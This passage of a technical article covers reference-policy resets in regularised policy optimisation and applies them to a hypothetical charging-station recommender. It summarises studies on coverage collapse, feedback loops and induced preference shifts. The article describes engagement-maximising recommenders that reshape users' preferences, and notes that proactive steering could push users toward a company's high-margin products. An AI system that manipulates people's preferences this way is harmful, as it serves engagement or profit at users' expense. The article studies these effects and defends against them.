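| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | −0.25 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
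| 4 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

Four rounds at $\alpha=1$ give the same policy as one round at $\alpha=0.25$. The divergence in each round is at most 0.28, but the four rounds together almost completely remove the driver's favourite station. A company that compared each version only with the previous one would see modest changes that eventually shrink.

When the record is poor, the method is meant to lose fidelity to it. Hu and colleagues tested it on a seven-by-seven grid with the goal in the top right corner, using a log from a policy that moved down or left 80% of the time. With a fixed reference policy and a large coefficient, the actor performed badly because it stayed too close to the log. With resets, it found the best route at every coefficient they tried. The log has four downward moves for every upward one. If moving up is worth 1 more than moving down, then by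 a rough calculation an actor with a fixed reference policy becomes more likely to move up than down only when the coefficient $\alpha$ is below 0.72. With resets, this happens at any coefficient, and it takes six rounds at $\alpha=4$.

The gains on D4RL depended on the quality of the log. The table averages scores over the three locomotion tasks.

| Logged behaviour | TD3+BC | With resets |
|---|---|---|
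| Random | 7.0 | 21.7 |
| Partly trained controller | 63.8 | 82.9 |
| Everything recorded while training that controller | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| Partly trained controller and expert | 99.6 | 104.0 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 106.4 |

Resets helped most with mediocre data and made almost no difference with expert data. On six ant mazes, where the actor has to join parts of different runs, the average score rose from 27.3 to 69.3. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, since Hu and colleagues say two of the method's settings may need adjusting for each task.

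Resets alone were unstable with neural networks, so these scores come from the version that splits the penalty between the latest actor and the original data. Hu and colleagues suspect that a few gradient steps solve each round only approximately, and that the errors build up over the rounds until the actor chooses actions outside the data. Giving the latest actor 50% or 70% of the total penalty usually worked best. At 10%, the actor learned quickly and then stalled, and at 90% it sometimes ended up worse because so little of the penalty kept it close to the original data.

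If the made-up driver's actor has a total coefficient of 2, split equally between the latest actor and the original record, it converges to (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) over repeated rounds. A designer can therefore get the stability of small steps without losing the driver's habits.

### Coverage collapse

Resets can also help when the reference policy is good. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary policy-gradient training can destroy a policy's coverage, which is how much probability it gives to the best actions, while the average reward keeps rising.

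An example with a different driver shows how this begins. The actor chooses stations A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, and their values are −10, −1 and 0. The average value is −3.6, so the advantages are −6.4, 2.6 and 3.6. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives the changes in the actor's scores, −1.92, 1.56 and 0.36. After one step of size one, the probabilities are 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05. The expected value rises from −3.6 to about −1.1, but the probability of C, the best station, halves. B gains the probability that A and C lose because the actor already chose B often.

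This problem is caused by the path that gradient steps take toward the optimum, not by the penalised objective. With the same starting probabilities, the objective's exact optimum at $\alpha=1$ would raise C's probability to 31%.

In the theorem's example, this effect is far more severe. The reference policy gives the best answer a probability of at least one in six, and training uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. The expected reward rises at every step, yet the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the maximum reward. The best answer then contributes almost nothing to the gradient, and training stalls for an exponentially long time. Drawing a handful of answers from the reference policy and keeping the best would have worked much better.

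A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't prevent this loss of coverage at any strength. The actor can end within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum only if the coefficient is about as small as $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak starts to pull the actor back only after most of the coverage is gone. With resets, the coefficient can stay large because each round needs only a small improvement. Gradient steps then stay in a region where they approximate the exact optimum well. Under exact optimisation, the best answer's probability never falls, since the factor $e^{Q/\alpha}$ is largest for that answer.

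Huang, Jiang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for rounds that are only approximately solved. If the best answer starts with a probability of one in six and $\alpha$ is 1, 249 rounds are enough to reduce the shortfall to 0.01. For most prompts, the best answer also keeps at least half its original probability throughout. However, each round's result in this example has to be very close to its exact optimum, within a KL divergence of about $6\times10^{-9}$. They note that training recipes often take only one to four gradient steps per round, so the theorem explains why resets help, but its guarantee doesn't cover common practice.

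Their setting is a bandit model of language-model training. The model repeatedly samples a new, complete answer and receives its reward, with no later states and no learned critic. The full guarantees on training time also assume a softmax policy over fixed features. An offline recommender gets no new samples and relies on a critic that may be wrong. If C's true value were −1, the same as B's, the critic's error of 1 would multiply the odds of choosing C over B by 2.7 in each round and by 55 over four rounds.

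### Continued training in ARMOR

A related failure appears in working language models. In the *ARMOR* experiments, KL penalties either delayed a mathematics model's decline without preventing it or stopped the model from improving. To find out why, Huang, Wu and colleagues trained the model for 100 more steps from its best checkpoint, which was also the reference policy, and measured the KL divergence in both directions. Raising the penalty's coefficient sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence it penalises, KL(actor || reference). The opposite divergence, KL(reference || actor), is large when the actor has stopped doing things the reference policy does, and it fell much more slowly. Huang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the actor was settling on a few familiar shortcuts and dropping other sound methods, which the penalty barely discourages.

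The direction of the penalty may not be the whole explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a flexible model keeps every peak of its target distribution under either direction, and the analysis of coverage collapse suggests that gradient steps can make rarer methods less likely during training. A small penalty coefficient could have the same effect. The measurements are consistent with all three explanations.

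ARMOR replaces the penalty with two changes. First, it includes one correct answer from the reference policy in each group of sampled answers, which trains the actor to keep producing such answers, much as an imitation loss would. Second, it calculates updates for a mixture of the actor and the reference policy, which allows larger increases or decreases in the probability of answers that the reference policy gives often.

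Average scores on three mathematics competitions rose from 40.6 to 45.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.6 to 54.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one. With a stronger baseline algorithm, the smaller model gained only 1.7 points and lost a little general knowledge. Huang, Wu and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by their scores on one of the three competitions, which probably inflates the results somewhat. Tests of the method's separate parts are more informative. Adding correct reference answers stopped the collapse, but scores then levelled off. Using the mixture alone raised the peak score, but scores still collapsed later.

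Resetting the reference policy to the latest actor every 80, 120 or 160 steps raised peak performance further than leaving it fixed. In tests of the ordinary KL penalty, using the original pretrained model as the reference policy made performance deteriorate rapidly. When ARMOR started from a checkpoint saved after the decline had begun, the model recovered but finished well below the one that started from the peak, so it matters which version a designer resets to.

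The closest equivalent for a recommender is to put some of the user's recorded choices into every training batch. ARMOR uses only reference answers that earn full reward, but a regulariser meant to preserve the user's tastes should replay choices regardless of their reward.

### Retraining as an unplanned reset

A company can reset its reference policy without meaning to. Once a recommender is in use, the log contains choices it influenced. If the company fits a new clone to that log each month, last month's actor influences this month's reference policy.

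If the made-up driver followed every recommendation, monthly retraining at $\alpha=1$ would reproduce the table of resets, and A would be nearly gone after four months. Following only some recommendations slows the drift. Suppose the driver follows the system on half of all visits and otherwise chooses as before, each month's clone uses only the previous month's visits, and the critic's values stay fixed. The share of recommendations that go to C rises from 21% in the first month to 40% in the second and 56% in the third, and levels off at 77%. C then accounts for about 41% of logged visits, although the driver's own habits have not changed. This happens without lowering $\alpha$, and the penalty measured against the latest log looks unremarkable.

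Freezing the record on the day the recommender launches would stop this drift, but the record would be out of date if the driver moved house. If the record keeps updating and a driver with 100 old visits makes 20 visits to a new station, D, then D's share is only 17%. Halving each visit's weight with every 20 later visits raises that share to 51%, but faster forgetting also lets the recommender's influence replace the old habits sooner. A better option is to store whether each visit followed a recommendation and update the reference policy mainly from visits that didn't. Even those visits are not completely independent of the recommender, since a driver who discovered C through the app may go back there unprompted.

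Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated this kind of feedback loop with monthly retraining over two years. They compared eight recommenders using purchase histories from Amazon and listening histories from Last.fm. A simulated user picks from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses from a mixture of popular items, personal favourites and a few unfamiliar things. None of the recommenders has a critic, so the results are about learning from a log that the system has influenced, without pursuing an external reward.

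They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. On the Amazon data, the coefficient for one recommender rose from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. With the same recommender, coffee, the most popular item, sold 36% more at 80% adoption than at 20%, while electrical outlets sold 86% less. For three of the recommenders, the overlap between different users' purchases more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

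The music data changed much less. The overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%, and a recommender that suggests items similar to past choices brought new listeners to niche artists. Concentration therefore depends on the recommender and the catalogue. Queues also limit concentration in charging because they lower the reward for choosing the most popular station, whereas a song's popularity doesn't make it harder to play.

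Effects on individuals were harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports that the loop broadens what each person buys while concentrating demand overall. Barlacchi and colleagues often found the same when they compared adoption rates after two years. But when they followed users over time at one adoption rate, each person's consumption became steadily less varied. This happened at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The simulated users favour popular items and past favourites, which would narrow their consumption even without a recommender. Field experiments, as Barlacchi and colleagues summarise them, also disagree about whether recommendations broaden or narrow individuals' choices.

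A concentrated log also affects new drivers, because their reference policies are based partly on the town's average shares. If the recommender has been sending everyone to one station, a new driver's reference policy starts out favouring that station.

### Shifts in the preferences themselves

In the monthly calculation, the driver's tastes stayed the same and only the log changed. A recommender can also change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies systems that maximise long-term engagement. Such a system can gain by moving users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy, and this registers as success on the usual engagement score.

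If the record is regularly updated, the regulariser gives no protection against gradual changes in behaviour that the system itself causes. Suppose a video service slowly moves a viewer from documentaries to angry political clips. After a year, the clips dominate the viewing history, and a penalty for leaving that history would discourage a return to documentaries.

Carroll and colleagues instead compare the user's current preferences with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which stands in for having no recommender at all. Let $x_t$ be the item the user chooses at time $t$, and let $u_t$ be the user's current preferences, written as a list of weights. The value of the item to the user is then $u_t^\top x_t$. The penalised objective adds the value that the same item would have had under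 each baseline:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[u_t^\top x_t+\nu_1\,u_0^\top x_t+\nu_2\,(u_t^{\text{random}})^\top x_t\right]$$

Here $u_0$ denotes the initial preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of each comparison. A system that shifts a user's preference from documentaries to angry clips scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

They tested this with simulated users whose preferences gradually shift to match their recommendations. The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences. The penalised version weights all three terms equally.

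| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised long-term engagement scored highest when judged by the preferences it had produced in its users, but what they ended up choosing had roughly no value when judged by their original preferences. Penalising the shift in preferences reduced engagement by about 30% and restored most of the value under both baselines.

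Nobody can observe preferences directly outside a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues trained a network on past recommendations and choices to predict how preferences would develop under a new system. A penalised recommender trained entirely on these predictions did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with a combined score of 15.52 against 16.05. But the network overestimated the combined score of the unpenalised long-term system, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the systems correctly, though a company using it to decide whether a system was safe enough to release would have underestimated the harm.

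The experiment shows that such a penalty can work, but it doesn't measure how often real systems shift preferences. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment in which a system could gain reward by changing users' preferences, and they assumed a known rule for how people choose given their preferences. They also warn against a system that tries to keep preferences static. People acquire new tastes for good reasons, and a penalty measured only from initial preferences would count every such change as harm.

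### Preference or habit

Both baselines treat a person's earlier preferences as worth protecting. Choice models make a more basic assumption, which is disputed, that past choices show what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that even the changing preferences in their model describe only how a person behaves at a given moment, and they cite psychological work arguing that actions create preferences as well as reveal them. If so, a driver may like A partly because they have gone there so often.

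Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a person whose habits and goals can conflict. One part of the simulated user learns by repetition which actions have paid off. Another part plans ahead using a model of what each action leads to. A weight $w$ combines their values:

$$Q_{\text{user}}(s,a)=w\,Q_{\text{goal}}(s,a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{habit}}(s,a)$$

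A record of choices can't separate a driver's habits from their goals. Suppose a driver's goals give A a value of −1 and C a value of 0, while habit gives A a value of 0 and C a value of −2. With a weight of $w=0.3$ on goals and 0.7 on habit, the combined values are −0.3 for A and −1.4 for C, and a softmax choice rule picks A 75% of the time. Going by goals alone, the driver would pick C 73% of the time. Another driver, whose habits and goals don't conflict, might value A's café enough to choose A 75% of the time. Both drivers have the same record, so they would get the same cloned policy. Pulling the actor toward that policy serves the second driver well but preserves a habit that the first would like to lose.

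Livella and colleagues apply their model to social media, simulating users whose short sessions can turn into long ones with bad after-effects. A recommender that only maximised engagement led most users who found its content addictive into compulsive use. Their alternative has two modules, one rewarded when the user accepts a recommendation and the other when the user avoids the content, with a penalty for prolonged use. At first, many users left the platform. Training both modules on every interaction produced more balanced use and much less addiction in 200 simulations for each type of user.

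This is limited evidence about people, since the users are artificial and the design assumes that long sessions are bad for them. But it does define precisely one way that following a person's past behaviour can conflict with the person's goals. In practice, separating habits from goals requires information that a list of choices lacks, such as what the person says afterwards or does after a break in routine.

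The case for fidelity as protection is strongest when the system causes the change. A record that predates the recommender can't contain preferences the recommender produced. Holding the actor near that record limits how far the system can steer someone, even if nobody knows which changes would be harmful. Carroll and colleagues' results support this, because counting the value of items under users' initial preferences was part of what stopped the long-term system from reshaping those preferences.

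The case against fidelity is strongest when the user wants to change and the system gets in the way. A person trying to watch fewer angry clips has thousands of them in their viewing history, and a strong regulariser would keep offering more. It would also keep recommending A to the driver who kept using it because nobody had mentioned the new chargers at C. Manipulation and growth both depart from the initial record, so a designer can't tell them apart from that record alone and has to know how the change came about. This is another reason to record whether each choice followed a recommendation.

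### Proactive recommendation and user controls

Proactive recommendation addresses the worry about entrenched habits by moving people toward something new. In *Tunable LLM-based Proactive Recommendation Agent*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) start with a target item the user is not yet interested in and recommend a series of items leading toward it. One language model, the adviser, revises the plan based on the user's responses, and a second, the actor, chooses the next item. A critic, also a language model, estimates the long-term benefit. The reward combines smooth transitions, progress toward the target and the user's acceptance of each item.

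Tests of the method used simulated users and data on video games and books. In the book data, the target rose by 1,277 places in the simulated user's ranking of 13,864 titles, compared with 846 for the best earlier method. Acceptance was about the same for both. For games, the target rose 433 places instead of 341, but acceptance was 0.59 instead of 0.65, so greater movement came with somewhat lower immediate satisfaction. Standard recommenders adapted to the task showed the opposite pattern. One suggested games that matched existing interests 98% of the time, but raised the target by only 90 places.

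Longer histories made users' interests harder to shift. The score for growth in interest fell from 2.29 with the last ten books as input to 0.88 with the last twenty. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that the older choices were stale and no longer reflected users' current interests, but this is a guess.

The method doesn't determine whether the new interest is good for the user. Wang, Gao and colleagues picked their targets at random, which is reasonable for testing whether steering works. A company could instead pick its highest-margin product, and the same training would lead users toward it in small, acceptable steps. This would probably count as an unsafe shift under Carroll and colleagues' measures. Proactive recommendation answers the objection about entrenched habits only if the user, or someone acting in the user's interest, chooses the target.

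Explicit controls let the user make that choice directly, and several correspond to quantities in the training objective. If the made-up driver says "stop suggesting A", the program can remove A from the reference policy and rescale the rest, which gives B a reference share of 0.83 and C 0.17. The best policy at $\alpha=1$ then recommends B 65% of the time and C 35%. If the driver marks last winter's visits as unrepresentative because of roadworks, the program can leave them out when it estimates the shares. The app could also offer a slider for the history weight. A driver is unlikely to know what $\varepsilon=0.5$ means, so the app could instead show how often each setting would send the driver to C, with the expected wait beside it.

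What people say they want is also imperfect evidence. A driver may ask for shorter waits and then ignore every suggestion to leave A, which the model of habits and goals allows for. The app should neither dismiss the request as insincere nor use it to override the refusals. It could ask again after a few weeks, showing how often the driver followed the advice and how much time that saved. If the driver still prefers A after seeing those figures, that is better evidence of a preference than a hundred earlier visits, because the driver now knows about the alternative.
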